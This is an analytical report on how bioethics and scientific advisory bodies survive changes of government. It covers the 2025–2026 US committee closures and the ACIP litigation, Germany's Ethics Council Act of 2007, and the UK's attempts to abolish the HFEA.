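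PCAST has therefore survived mostly as a name and a function. Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under Obama, said that PCASTs usually reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them. Until 2017, the bioethics commissions had much the same history. Clinton, Bush and Obama each had one and chose its members. Each also gave his commission a new name, which makes the breaks between them look sharper than those between PCASTs. After 2017, presidents continued to appoint science advisers but no longer appointed bioethicists.

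The most likely reason is that PCAST helps presidents do things they already want to do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes its purpose as promoting American innovation and competitiveness, which any president would support, and lists two of the president's advisers as its co-chairs. The president can also use PCAST's seats to bring in business leaders whose cooperation he wants. A bioethics commission is more likely to advise restraint, and its subjects often involve embryos and abortion, where almost any advice will anger part of the president's own party.

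## US advisory committees since 2025

In February 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. No presidential bioethics commission existed by then, but agencies ended more than 100 scientific advisory committees that year. These cuts are better evidence of whether legal protection helps committees survive than the history of the commissions is, because one administration dealt with hundreds of committees at once, including some that Congress had required and others that depended entirely on an agency head.

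### How many committees closed

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 273 advisory committees in January 2025, more than any other federal agency. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that HHS ended 75 of them that year. The group combined the government's database of advisory committees with official notices and news reports. Its tables mistakenly list one committee twice and include two that belonged to the foreign aid agency. The journal Nature analyzed the government's data separately and counted 77, in an article reprinted by Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. HHS had ended only two committees in fiscal year 2024. Since 1997, when the public data begin, it had ended more than ten in a year only once.

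Most of these committees had nothing to do with ethics. Public Citizen found that 49 of the 75 were at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where most evaluated the scientific merit of grant applications. The other 26 were elsewhere in the department and covered subjects from organ transplants to rural health.

Neither total includes committees that still existed but had stopped meeting. Nature found that HHS held 91 committee meetings open to the public in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. Counts for the whole government vary more. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that science agencies ended committees in 2025, and that the Union of Concerned Scientists, another advocacy group, put the figure at 150.

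### The administration's reasons

The order's stated aims included cutting "Government waste and abuse" and promoting innovation. The White House told reporters that the committees it had closed were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain individual closures. A spokesman told Nature that the government's many advisory committees had done little to inform policy during the pandemic. An HHS spokeswoman said the old committees had allowed Americans to remain the sickest people in the developed world despite enormous spending on health care.

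Closing some committees was probably sensible. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several NIH panels, agreed that agencies should review their committees regularly because some outlive their purpose. The Department of Energy replaced six specialist panels with one general committee, and NASA described its closures as a merger. A former member of one of the energy panels worried that the new committee would know too little about each field, but the department at least kept a source of outside advice.

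The official reasons fit other cases badly. HHS closed a committee on long COVID before it first met, so nobody could have known whether it was effective. The savings were also often small, since most members of these committees are volunteers.

### The human research protections committee

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections was the closest to a national bioethics body among the committees that closed. It dated from 2003 and advised HHS on protecting people who take part in research, the subject Congress gave the National Commission in 1974. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) lists research on children and the use of artificial intelligence in human studies among the committee's recent topics.

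HHS cancelled the committee's meeting of 19 March 2025 and, according to a notice on its website, ended the committee effective 31 March. Bourque and Hesse, both health lawyers, expected this to save almost nothing because all the members were volunteers. The department also cut back the office that the committee advised, which oversees the ethics boards that review research at hospitals and universities. Public Citizen reported that the office lost its director and shrank to about ten staff, when it needed about forty.

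To save money, HHS also ended the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee in June 2025. The committee was a public forum on the safety and ethics of new biotechnology, and had worked under presidents of both parties for fifty years. It began in 1975 as a committee on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and NIH gave it a broader remit in 2019. At the committee's last meeting, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, told members that he was still committed to seeking advice.

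Seven former members of the human research protections committee then founded an independent committee. After the Commerce Department closed a scientific committee on the census in March 2025, its members also set up their own version and published recommendations. Autism researchers formed an independent panel in March 2026.

A government cannot close such a committee or choose its members, but it has no duty to supply staff or information, send officials to meetings or reply to recommendations. The founders keep their expertise and can still speak publicly, which may be enough if their main audience is other scientists or the public. The committee is a poor substitute for an official one if the aim is to change what a department does.

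### Committees with and without a statute

Neither Public Citizen nor Nature sorted the closed and surviving committees by legal basis, so their figures cannot show whether statutory committees closed less often, though individual cases give some indication.

| Committee | Legal position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human research protections committee | Health secretary's own committee | HHS ended it in March 2025 |
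| Long COVID committee | Health secretary's own committee | HHS ended it in 2025, before its first meeting |
| Risk Communication Advisory Committee | Created by Congress | Exists in law, but inactive |
| Scientific Management Review Board | Required by Congress | Exists in law, but NIH did not convene it in 2025 |
| Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee | Must report to Congress | HHS appointed 21 new members in January 2026 |
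| Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices | Insurance law relies on its recommendations | The health secretary dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 |
| National Science Board | Oversees a federal agency by law | The administration dismissed all 22 members in April 2026 |

The administration closed the health secretary's two committees. The other five still exist in law, but each has lost its members or stopped meeting. The table consists mostly of cases that made the news, so it leaves out statutory committees that continued as before. It shows that a statute sometimes fails to protect a committee's work, but not how often.

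Under Joe Biden, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended closing its Risk Communication Advisory Committee. Only Congress can do that, so the government's database lists the committee as "administratively inactive". The same label appears in Public Citizen's tables for more than two dozen HHS committees, including a hospital council founded in 1946. Many statutory committees therefore survive formally only as database entries, an arrangement that governments of both parties seem to have found convenient.

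The Scientific Management Review Board is a more serious case because NIH had an obvious use for it. According to Wolinetz, NIH's leaders had traditionally relied on the board and the director's advisory committee when reorganising the agency or shifting its funding. In 2025 they cut thousands of research projects and centralised grant review without convening either. The board still existed by statute, but nobody was required to seek its advice.

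A statute does more to keep a committee running if the agency needs the committee's approval for something it wants to do. By law, NIH's institutes must submit grants to their advisory councils before awarding them. Senator Patty Murray told Bhattacharya in February 2026 that NIH had not replaced council members as their terms ended, and that more than half of the institutes would have no voting council members by the end of the year. He replied that he had ordered the institutes to nominate new members and that there would be no delay. These councils are not ethics bodies, but they have an advantage that the Ethics Advisory Board lacked, because NIH cannot simply stop awarding grants.

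### Replacing the members

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines, but kept the committee itself. He accused it of being a "rubber stamp" for drug companies and appointed new members. Scientists and medical organisations objected that some of them had a history of promoting scepticism about vaccines. Most private health insurers must cover the vaccines that the committee recommends, so a secretary who wants to change vaccine policy has more to gain from controlling the committee than from closing it.

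The autism committee changed more slowly. Its members' terms expired in March 2025, according to Public Citizen, and it met once that year although its charter required two meetings. In January 2026 HHS appointed 21 new members, at least eight of whom support the disproven theory that vaccines cause autism. Expired terms make this kind of capture easy because the government does not have to dismiss anyone. In March HHS cancelled the new members' first meeting.

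In late April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, even though the board's duties are set out in law. The board oversees the National Science Foundation as well as advising it. A White House spokesperson said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, raised constitutional questions because the Senate does not confirm the board's members. The White House wanted to update the law. If its reading is right, the problem lay in the statute, and any replacements would face the same objection until Congress acted.

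Gostin, in *You serve at the pleasure of the president*, argues that removing advisers en masse concentrates power in the health secretary, because committees are an independent check on an agency's decisions. The administration dismissed him from an NIH advisory board in August 2025, so he is not a neutral observer. But he describes the legal position largely accurately, since Kennedy needed no new law or court ruling to remove 17 advisers at once.

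### The vaccine committee in court

The choice of replacements proved easier to challenge than the dismissals. The American Academy of Pediatrics and six other medical groups sued Kennedy in 2025 over changes to vaccine policy and later broadened the case to cover the new committee. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled for them at a preliminary stage. He found that the appointments probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires committees to be fairly balanced, and that some members lacked the necessary expertise.

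Murphy suspended the appointments of thirteen committee members, all the votes those members had taken, and a January 2026 memorandum that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, a Malone News commentary hostile to the ruling, describes all three suspensions in detail.

A judge used FACA's balance requirement to stop a cabinet secretary's appointees from acting and to suspend what they had already done, which is a stronger result than the requirement's loose wording would suggest.

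But the ruling did not restore a working committee. The 17 former members did not return, and the committee has not met since December 2025. HHS later rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and emphasise the risks of vaccines. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* reports that experts told The Guardian Kennedy could appoint new members by the proper procedure at any time. In October 2026 HHS was seeking nominations.

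The FDA approved a new influenza vaccine from Moderna in August 2026, but the committee has not been able to recommend it. If the committee doesn't recommend it until January 2027, many insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029, and patients could have to pay for it themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

The government appealed in April, and both sides accuse it of moving slowly. The medical groups said in June that HHS had stalled the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Siri, a lawyer who attacks the ruling in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, complains that the Justice Department offered no evidence of the new members' credentials and challenged only the suspension of their appointments. If he is right about the evidence, the case is a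 weaker precedent than it looks, because another judge might accept a similar committee if the government defended it properly. Even if the government wins the appeal, the old votes and the new vaccine schedule will remain suspended.

The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026 and did not rule that day. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on. The medical groups also had to defend their right to sue. They based it on their representatives' service on the committee's liaison panels, according to *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter whose publisher has tried to join the case on the other side. An ethics council without such partners might have nobody who could go to court for it.

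FACA also helped opponents of a climate panel at the Department of Energy. In April 2025 the energy secretary picked five researchers who disputed mainstream climate science, and they wrote a report in private. Two advocacy groups sued, and in January 2026, after the report was already public, a court found that the department had broken the Act. Both lawsuits concerned how an agency takes outside advice and could not force it to take any.

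Agencies have also avoided FACA's requirements. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the FDA held six "expert panels" that did not follow them. At the panel on hormone treatment for menopause, the public could not testify and the panellists made no recorded statements about conflicts of interest. The FDA later removed most of the boxed warnings, its most prominent type of warning, from oestrogen products.

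### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has sometimes tried to protect members of public bodies by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service did not fit his priorities, a reason the statute did not allow. The court held, by six votes to three, that the statute's restriction was unconstitutional.

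The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the subordinates who exercise it. In 1935 the court had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from removal because it considered their work partly judicial and partly legislative. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the majority now pointed to the FTC's executive powers to make rules with the force of law, decide cases in-house and sue on behalf of the United States. Congress has created more than two dozen multi-member agencies whose members had similar protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

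The court left one exception, for a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". A purely advisory council seems to qualify, because it makes no binding rules, decides no cases and brings no lawsuits. On this reading, Congress could still give the members of a national ethics council fixed terms and bar the president from dismissing them without cause.

Relying on this would be unwise. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices Congress creates carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Neither resembles an advisory council. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language about the president's power over "his subordinates" was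 extraordinarily broad. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt. The board investigates industrial accidents and recommends changes, but it does not regulate companies. If its members lose their protection, members of an ethics council that does more than write reports could lose theirs too.

The ruling concerns the removal of members, so it does not allow a president to abolish a body that Congress created. It also does not affect the rules on members' qualifications and committee balance, on which the vaccine case depends. It would most clearly affect an American bioethics regulator. Issuing and refusing licences is executive work, so a president could dismiss the people who do it before their statutory terms ended.

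## Germany's Ethics Council before and after its statute

Gerhard Schröder's government set up Germany's National Ethics Council by cabinet decision in 2001. In 2007 the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passed an act that replaced it with the German Ethics Council, which still operates. The two councils covered the same field, had about the same number of seats and shared many members, so comparing them is a fairer way to compare legal forms than comparing bodies in different countries.

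### The chancellor's council

In March 2000 the Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry on law and ethics in modern medicine, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. Chancellor Schröder's council started work in May 2001. According to IMABE, a bioethics institute in Vienna, the cabinet appointed the council on Schröder's initiative, and he named up to 25 members for four years, with a possible second four-year term. Serving ministers and members of parliament could not join.

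The two bodies' work soon overlapped. Both reported on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, the commission in its *Zweiter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Recht und Ethik der modernen Medizin* (Bundestag, 2001). In the final debate on the new act, Ilse Aigner (CDU/CSU) said that their rivalry had not always helped the reputation of either (Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 16/94*, 2007).

The dispute intensified in June 2005, when Schröder extended the council's term by four years with an election approaching. Stafford reported in *German ethics council under fire* that CDU/CSU politicians called the council superfluous and said it mainly promoted the chancellor's views. They wanted the commission of inquiry to handle bioethics.

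The CDU/CSU came first in the election that September, and Angela Merkel became chancellor two months later. Her cabinet could have closed the council at once, much as Obama dismissed Bush's council in 2009, but the council continued for almost two years. The commission of inquiry, which the council's critics had preferred, ended with the old parliament, and nobody revived it.

The council did not yet have a statute to protect it during this change of chancellor. It probably survived because Merkel governed in coalition with Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD), who had little reason to let her scrap a council that their own chancellor had created.

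### Passing the Ethics Council Act

Merkel's government launched a bill for a new council in July 2006. It kept much of the old design, including the ban on serving politicians and a budget of about €2 million a year, but changed who chose the members. Parliament had had no say in the old council's membership. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2007), the report of the committee that examined the bill, the government thought that it and parliament should both choose the members of a council that advised them both.

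Thomas Rachel, who had sat on the commission of inquiry for the CDU/CSU, opened the final debate as a junior minister in the research ministry. In opposition, his party had complained that the council belonged to the chancellor. Once in government, the party let parliament nominate half the council's members but did not move ethics advice into parliament.

The Greens and the Left wanted a permanent ethics committee of the Bundestag, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. They praised the two commissions of inquiry but thought such commissions were unsuited to long-term work. The Free Democrats (FDP) supported the new council but also proposed a separate board of twenty members of parliament.

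Reinhard Loske, who spoke for the Greens, accused the government of presuming to tell parliament how to take advice. He thought bioethics raised questions of social policy, which elected politicians should help examine from the start. He also disliked closed meetings. The original bill had made them the rule. The committee had amended it so that meetings would normally be public, but the council could still close any meeting it chose.

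Loske also objected to how the split nomination would work. The governing parties would propose thirteen members through the cabinet, and their Bundestag majority was large enough to fill ten of parliament's thirteen seats as well. That would give them 23 of the 26 members and leave one for each of the three opposition parties. René Röspel of the SPD, who spoke before Loske, acknowledged that critics often raised this point. He attributed the imbalance to the size of the coalition and invited all parties to agree on a varied list of names.

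The objection applies to most German governments, though less strongly. A chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag, so the same parties usually choose both halves of the council. In the United States, a similar split could give the president's opponents real power, because they often control Congress. The German rule mainly stops the chancellor's office from choosing the whole council alone, since the government must get half the names through parliament.

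Ilja Seifert of the Left said the council would be the servant of two masters. Aigner defended excluding politicians, arguing that people should not sit on a body that advises them. She also thought the old council had lacked democratic legitimacy from the start, because the government had set it up without parliament.

In the lead committee, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the FDP voted for the bill. The Greens and one member of the Left voted against it, while two other members of the Left and one Social Democrat abstained. The Left's representatives welcomed giving an advisory council of this kind a basis in law. The Bundestag passed the act on 26 April 2007.

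The opponents still wanted the country to have an ethics body, but a different one. Outside parliament, IMEW's *Stellungnahme zur geplanten Einrichtung eines Deutschen Ethikrats* (2006), a critical statement from a Berlin ethics institute, also treated the need for advice as undisputed. Shortly before the vote, the old council had annoyed some members of parliament by proposing, as Seifert described it, to treat people as organ donors unless they objected. Loske called the proposal outrageous but still wanted a permanent ethics body that included politicians.

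### Seven months without a council

The act took effect on 1 August 2007 but did not keep the old council in office until the new one was ready. The old council last met on 11 September 2007, and the new one first met on 11 April 2008, according to a press release from the new council, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2008).

The German Ethics Council's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) says that the members did not begin substantive work until June 2008. The council's office lost one post in the changeover from the old council and did not have a full staff until that November. The council published its first opinion, on the anonymous abandonment of newborn babies, in November 2009, more than two years after the old council's last meeting.

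The Bundestag gave the new council €1.695 million a year, about €300,000 less than the government had assumed when it proposed the act. It also refused to pay for verbatim records of the council's public meetings from 2009 onwards. These were small cuts by a parliament that had just voted for the council, but they show that the act did not settle the council's funding.

Baureithel (2008) pointed out in *Neuer Mix mit wenig überraschenden Zutaten* that half the new members came from the old council, including both of its former chairs. She thought the parties had got round the ban on sitting politicians by nominating retired ones, among them a former federal minister and a former state premier. The new council's first chair, Edzard Schmidt-Jortzig, had been justice minister in the 1990s. Baureithel expected the council to favour researchers, as critics said its predecessor had.

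In its first year, the statute gave Germany much the same council as before, but with a smaller budget and a long interruption. The statute could not help the council survive until a new government took office.

### How the act works

The act has eleven short sections and no expiry date (German Ethics Council 2007, English translation). The president of the Bundestag appoints the 26 members, half on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the government's. They serve for four years and may serve a second term. The act requires them to represent a variety of ethical approaches but provides no way to check this. Members of the federal and state parliaments and governments may not join.

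The council chooses its own topics. The Bundestag or the government may ask it for an opinion, but by the end of 2008 neither had done so. If the council depended on such requests, a government could silence it by making none. The committee also changed the bill so that the council would deal "in particular" with the life sciences, which lets it take up neighbouring subjects too.

The president of the Bundestag sets up the council's office, which reports to the council's chair. In 2008 the office was at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. The federal state pays for the council and its office from the Bundestag's budget. A minister who dislikes one of the council's opinions therefore does not control its staff, whereas the head of an American agency often controls the staff of a committee that advises the agency. The majority in the Bundestag can still cut the council's budget.

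Members may resign, but the act gives nobody an express power to dismiss them, so a German government that wants different members has to wait for terms to end. This is a considerable advantage over the American committees whose members a minister or president can dismiss at will.

The timing of those terms strengthens this protection. The first members started in April 2008, about a year and a half before the next election, so most of them stayed on under the government that came to power in October 2009, until April 2012. The act does not mention elections, so this may have been an accident of the delayed start. A member who replaces someone who left early also gets a full four-year term instead of the remainder of the old one, which has spread out some appointments over the years.

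The act does not require the government or the Bundestag to answer the council's opinions, as the US National Research Act required the health secretary to do in the 1970s. It sets no deadline for proposing new members. It does not let members stay until their successors take office, whereas Bush's 2001 order let members of his council do so.

### The parliamentary board that lapsed

On the day it passed the act, the Bundestag also resolved to create a parliamentary advisory board on ethics. The CDU/CSU and the SPD had proposed the board, made up of nine members of parliament, as a link with the new council. Loske called it a reading circle and a postman. It could receive the council's opinions and pass them on within the Bundestag, but it could not hold hearings or make recommendations of its own.

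The board started work in April 2008 and ended with that parliamentary term in 2009. In May 2010, 241 members from the SPD, the Greens and the Left asked the Bundestag to set up a new one with eighteen members and wider powers. The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, called this the largest group motion in the history of the Federal Republic. The CDU/CSU and the FDP, which by then formed the government, voted the motion down in committee that December, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2011). The CDU/CSU had co-sponsored the original board, and the FDP had said in 2007 that it could vote for that board.

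Comparing the council with the board provides the best German evidence that an open-ended statute helps a body last. The two dated from the same day, dealt with the same subject and had support from the same parties. After the 2009 election the council carried on without a vote, but the board needed a new one and did not get it.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. The board had few powers, and its report recorded disagreements over its purpose. The 2010 motion also asked for a stronger board than the one that had lapsed, so the governing parties were rejecting more than a renewal. They might have kept the council even if it had needed a vote, since it was more visible and did more work than the board.

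### Late appointments and empty seats

The council's most serious difficulty so far came in 2024. Most members' terms ended that spring, including the chair's, Alena Buyx. Olaf Scholz's coalition government of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP then failed for months to agree on candidates. The president of the Bundestag, Bärbel Bas, appointed the new members with effect from 10 October, about half a year late, as the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported.

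Four members were still in office from earlier appointments because they had replaced people who left early. The other 21 started new terms in October, so for roughly half a year a council with 26 seats seems to have had only four members. It existed in law throughout but could hardly have produced an opinion that represented "a pluralist spectrum of opinion", as the act requires. The new council planned its first meeting for 14 November, which turned out to be about a week after Scholz's coalition broke up.

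The governing parties disagreed about whom to appoint and had no deadline for settling it. There is no sign that the government wanted to harm the council. Deadlock over appointments had helped end the US Congress's bioethics committee in 1989, but that committee also had a closing date, whereas the German council had none and could wait for the parties to agree.

A rule that let members stay until their successors were appointed would have kept the council working. But a government happy with the existing members could keep them for years by proposing nobody. The act could limit these extensions to, say, six months, or let the Bundestag fill the government's seats if the government missed a deadline.

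The council of 2024 also started one member short. The Bundestag rejected the candidate of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, so only 25 people took office. In 2008 each opposition party had been able to name one member, but this was a custom. The act provides only for proposals by the Bundestag as a whole, so a majority can refuse a candidate from any smaller party.

Another seat fell vacant in March 2025, when Muna Tatari, an Islamic theologian nominated by the government, left early. Her successor, Rana Alsoufi, joined on 1 April 2026, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Rana Alsoufi in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen* (2026). The vacancy began just after a federal election, and the new government took office in May 2025, which explains the first two months. The remaining eleven are harder to excuse, since the government had to find only one person. The council could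 manage without one member, but it seems to have lacked a specialist in Islamic ethics during that year.

### Changes of government

The council has continued to produce substantial work despite these vacancies. In December 2026 it published an opinion on care that ran to more than 100 pages and made 31 recommendations (Deutschlandfunk, 2026). It rejected insurance that would cover the full cost of care in a home, because this would mainly protect the inheritances of wealthy families. It proposed keeping the existing partial insurance and adding funded savings. Governments may well find parts of this advice unwelcome.

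Since its first meeting in 2008, the council has continued through two changes of chancellor and five changes of coalition, if the FDP's departure from Scholz's government in November 2024 counts as one.

| In office from | Chancellor | Governing parties | How those parties voted on the act in the lead committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Angela Merkel | CDU/CSU, SPD | For, with one SPD abstention |
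| October 2009 | Angela Merkel | CDU/CSU, FDP | For |
| December 2013 | Angela Merkel | CDU/CSU, SPD | For, with one SPD abstention |
| December 2021 | Olaf Scholz | SPD, Greens, FDP | SPD and FDP for, Greens against |
| November 2024 | Olaf Scholz | SPD, Greens | SPD for, Greens against |
| May 2025 | Friedrich Merz | CDU/CSU, SPD | For, with one SPD abstention |

This record looks much better than that of the American presidential commissions, which no later president renewed. But no German government appears to have tried to abolish the council or replace all its members at once. Every chancellor since 2007 has come from a party that voted for the act. The Greens opposed it, but they were never the largest party in a government, and they had no obvious reason to want the council gone, since their complaint in 2007 was that parliament would have too little influence.

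Merkel, in 2005, was the only chancellor to take office after her own party had attacked the existing council, which at the time rested on a cabinet decision. The council kept working through the change of government, and she then replaced it with a similar body with a firmer legal basis. France had also moved its committee from a decree to a statute, in 1994. In both countries, politicians gave a statute to a body they already wanted to keep, so the political support behind the German act probably explains some of the council's long life.

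The act would also protect the council less from a determined German government than a similar act would in the United States. A chancellor with a reliable majority in the Bundestag could probably have the act repealed within months, whereas an American president may need votes from a Congress controlled by the other party. Repeal would still require a bill, a public debate and the agreement of coalition partners. A cabinet decision could have ended the old council much more easily.

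A government that wanted to weaken the council could decline to propose anyone for its half of the seats, which would be easier than repealing the act. The act does not say what happens in that case, and most of the current members' terms end in October 2028.

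## The UK fertility regulator and the attempts to abolish it

No German government appears to have wanted to abolish the Ethics Council, so its statute has never been seriously tested. British governments have twice announced that they would abolish the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research, and both times changed their minds. Both governments had a majority in the House of Commons and could have passed the necessary law, so the HFEA's statute cannot be the only reason it still exists.

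### What the authority does

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the HFEA, following a report by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Speaking for the government in Parliament, Baroness Blake described it as the world's first dedicated regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research (Hansard, 2026). It covers the whole UK.

The Department of Health and Social Care's framework agreement for 2026 to 2029 lists the duties of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) (DHSC, 2026). The HFEA licenses and inspects fertility clinics and laboratories that work with human embryos, and maintains a code of practice for them. It also keeps a register of the treatments that licensed clinics provide, their outcomes, and everyone who has donated eggs, sperm or embryos. People born from donations can find out who their donor was when they turn 18, so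 somebody has to maintain these records for decades.

Clinics pay the authority fees, and the government adds a grant. The health secretary decides the authority's funding and the department approves its budget, which limits any independence from ministers that the fees might give it.

The health secretary also appoints all the members. The chair and deputy chair may not be doctors, or anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body or helped to commission or fund research on them. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must come from these groups. These rules limit whom the health secretary can appoint but, unlike Germany's act, do not divide the power of appointment. A health secretary who disliked the authority's decisions could change its direction by replacing members as their terms ended.

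As a regulator, the HFEA is harder to close than an advisory body because someone else would have to take over its legal duties. British clinics need a licence to offer IVF, and almost 21,000 babies were born from IVF in 2023, about one UK birth in 32. The US government let federally funded IVF research stop after it closed the Ethics Advisory Board, but a British government seems unlikely to let treatment stop for so many patients.

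However, this protects the licensing work more than the organisation that does it. Both plans to abolish the HFEA would have kept the licensing system and handed it to another body.

### The merger plan of 2005

In 2005 Tony Blair's Labour government announced that it would merge the HFEA with the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which regulates the storage and use of human organs and tissue. A 2004 act had only just created the HTA. Ministers planned to call the merged body the Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos (RATE).

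The merger needed an act of Parliament because both regulators had been created by statute. The government included it in a draft bill in 2007, but a joint committee of MPs and peers advised against it, and ministers dropped it that autumn. The act that Parliament passed in 2008 updated the rules on fertility treatment and left the HFEA in place.

Davies, Brannan and colleagues write in *Ethics briefing*, a 2013 article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, that the government spent two years trying to persuade people of the plan's benefits but was then persuaded by the arguments against it. The authors worked for the British Medical Association, which later opposed the second attempt, so they had a side in the dispute.

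Labour had been in power since 1997, so this first attempt had little to do with a change of government, although Gordon Brown had replaced Blair as prime minister a few months before the reversal. The plan would have ended the HFEA as a separate organisation but kept its powers together in one specialist regulator, which would have continued to regulate embryo research.

### The plan of 2010

The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in May 2010 promised to cut the number of health arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. This was part of what politicians called a "bonfire of the quangos". According to Davies and colleagues, the government marked 192 public bodies for abolition, including the HFEA and the HTA.

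In July 2010 the health department announced that the two regulators would stay for the time being but lose their functions to other bodies by 2015. Most would go to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and other care providers in England. The regulation of embryo research would go to a new Health Research Authority.

The Public Bodies Act, which became law on 14 December 2011, then gave ministers a faster way to change or abolish the bodies it listed. They could do so by secondary legislation, which means drafting an order that parliament accepts or rejects as a whole, without debating a new bill. They still had to consult first.

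The Department of Health's *Consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2012) opened on 28 June and ran for three months. The government's preferred option was to divide the HFEA's work between the CQC and the Health Research Authority, move the HTA's work to the CQC, and abolish both regulators. The second option was similar but sent a few functions elsewhere. Under the third, the HFEA and the HTA would keep their functions and save more money.

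The government had a reasonable case. More than 90 per cent of HFEA-licensed centres were already regulated by the CQC or worked in premises it registered. Over forty hospitals and other establishments in England had to deal with all three regulators, which had similar requirements. Earl Howe, the minister responsible, praised both bodies and wrote that the proposals were "in no way a criticism of the role they have fulfilled".

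The department sent the consultation to about 350 organisations and individuals and received 109 responses. This table shows respondents' views on the first option, as reported in the Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013).

| Respondents who commented on | For | Possibly | Against | No clear view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
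| The HFEA only | 5 | 6 | 27 | 2 | 40 |
| The HTA only | 1 | 1 | 36 | 1 | 39 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 30 |
| All | 9 | 9 | 82 | 9 | 109 |

Three-quarters of the responses opposed the transfer. The responses came from people and organisations with a strong interest in the subject, so they do not show what the wider public thought. Only eleven were from individuals, and the two threatened regulators argued for their own survival. But the opponents also included the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Surgeons, the Wellcome Trust (a large funder of medical research) and the Church of England, whose interests in embryo research usually differ.

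The HFEA had less support than the HTA. About a third of the respondents who commented only on the HFEA did not oppose the transfer. The British Fertility Society, which represents many of the professionals the HFEA regulates, supported the transfer. The society thought IVF had become a mainstream procedure that no longer needed its own regulator.

On 25 January 2013 the government announced that it would keep both bodies. The Department of Health had decided "on balance" not to pursue a transfer "at this time". It told both regulators to find further savings and ordered an immediate independent review of how they worked. The review would also consider merging them, an idea Labour had dropped in 2007. Justin McCracken, who had run the Health Protection Agency, carried out the review and later that year advised against a merger.

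### Why ministers gave up

The need for legislation delayed both plans but did not block either. In 2007, it meant that opponents could try to persuade a parliamentary committee. By the end of 2011, however, the coalition could move the HFEA's functions without another act, so the authority had already lost much of its statutory protection when it was reprieved more than a year later.

Ministers may have had another reason to avoid a bill about the HFEA, because a bill to reorganise regulators would let MPs and peers propose amendments on embryo research, surrogacy or access to IVF. In the 2026 debate Baroness Deech, a former chair of the authority, warned of the risk that "legislators will pile in with restrictions" when parliament reforms fertility law. The coalition could avoid this by using the Public Bodies Act, an option the Labour government of 2007 did not have.

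The delay mattered mainly because it gave opponents time to object. The coalition took almost seventeen months after its announcement to pass the Public Bodies Act, and another six to open the consultation. By then it had received what the Department of Health called "significant representations" from people who wanted to keep the two bodies, or at least to keep their functions together. The department also held a workshop for about forty organisations during the consultation. The members of Bush's bioethics council had no such opportunity before the Obama administration dismissed them in 2009.

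Opponents had several good arguments against the plan to divide the HFEA's functions. The CQC worked only in England, while the HFEA covered the whole UK, so the government would have had to extend the CQC's powers to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where other bodies already regulated health care. The Academy of Medical Sciences pointed out that clinics in those countries would not get the main promised benefit of having fewer regulators to deal with. Some respondents also saw no benefit in separating research from treatment.

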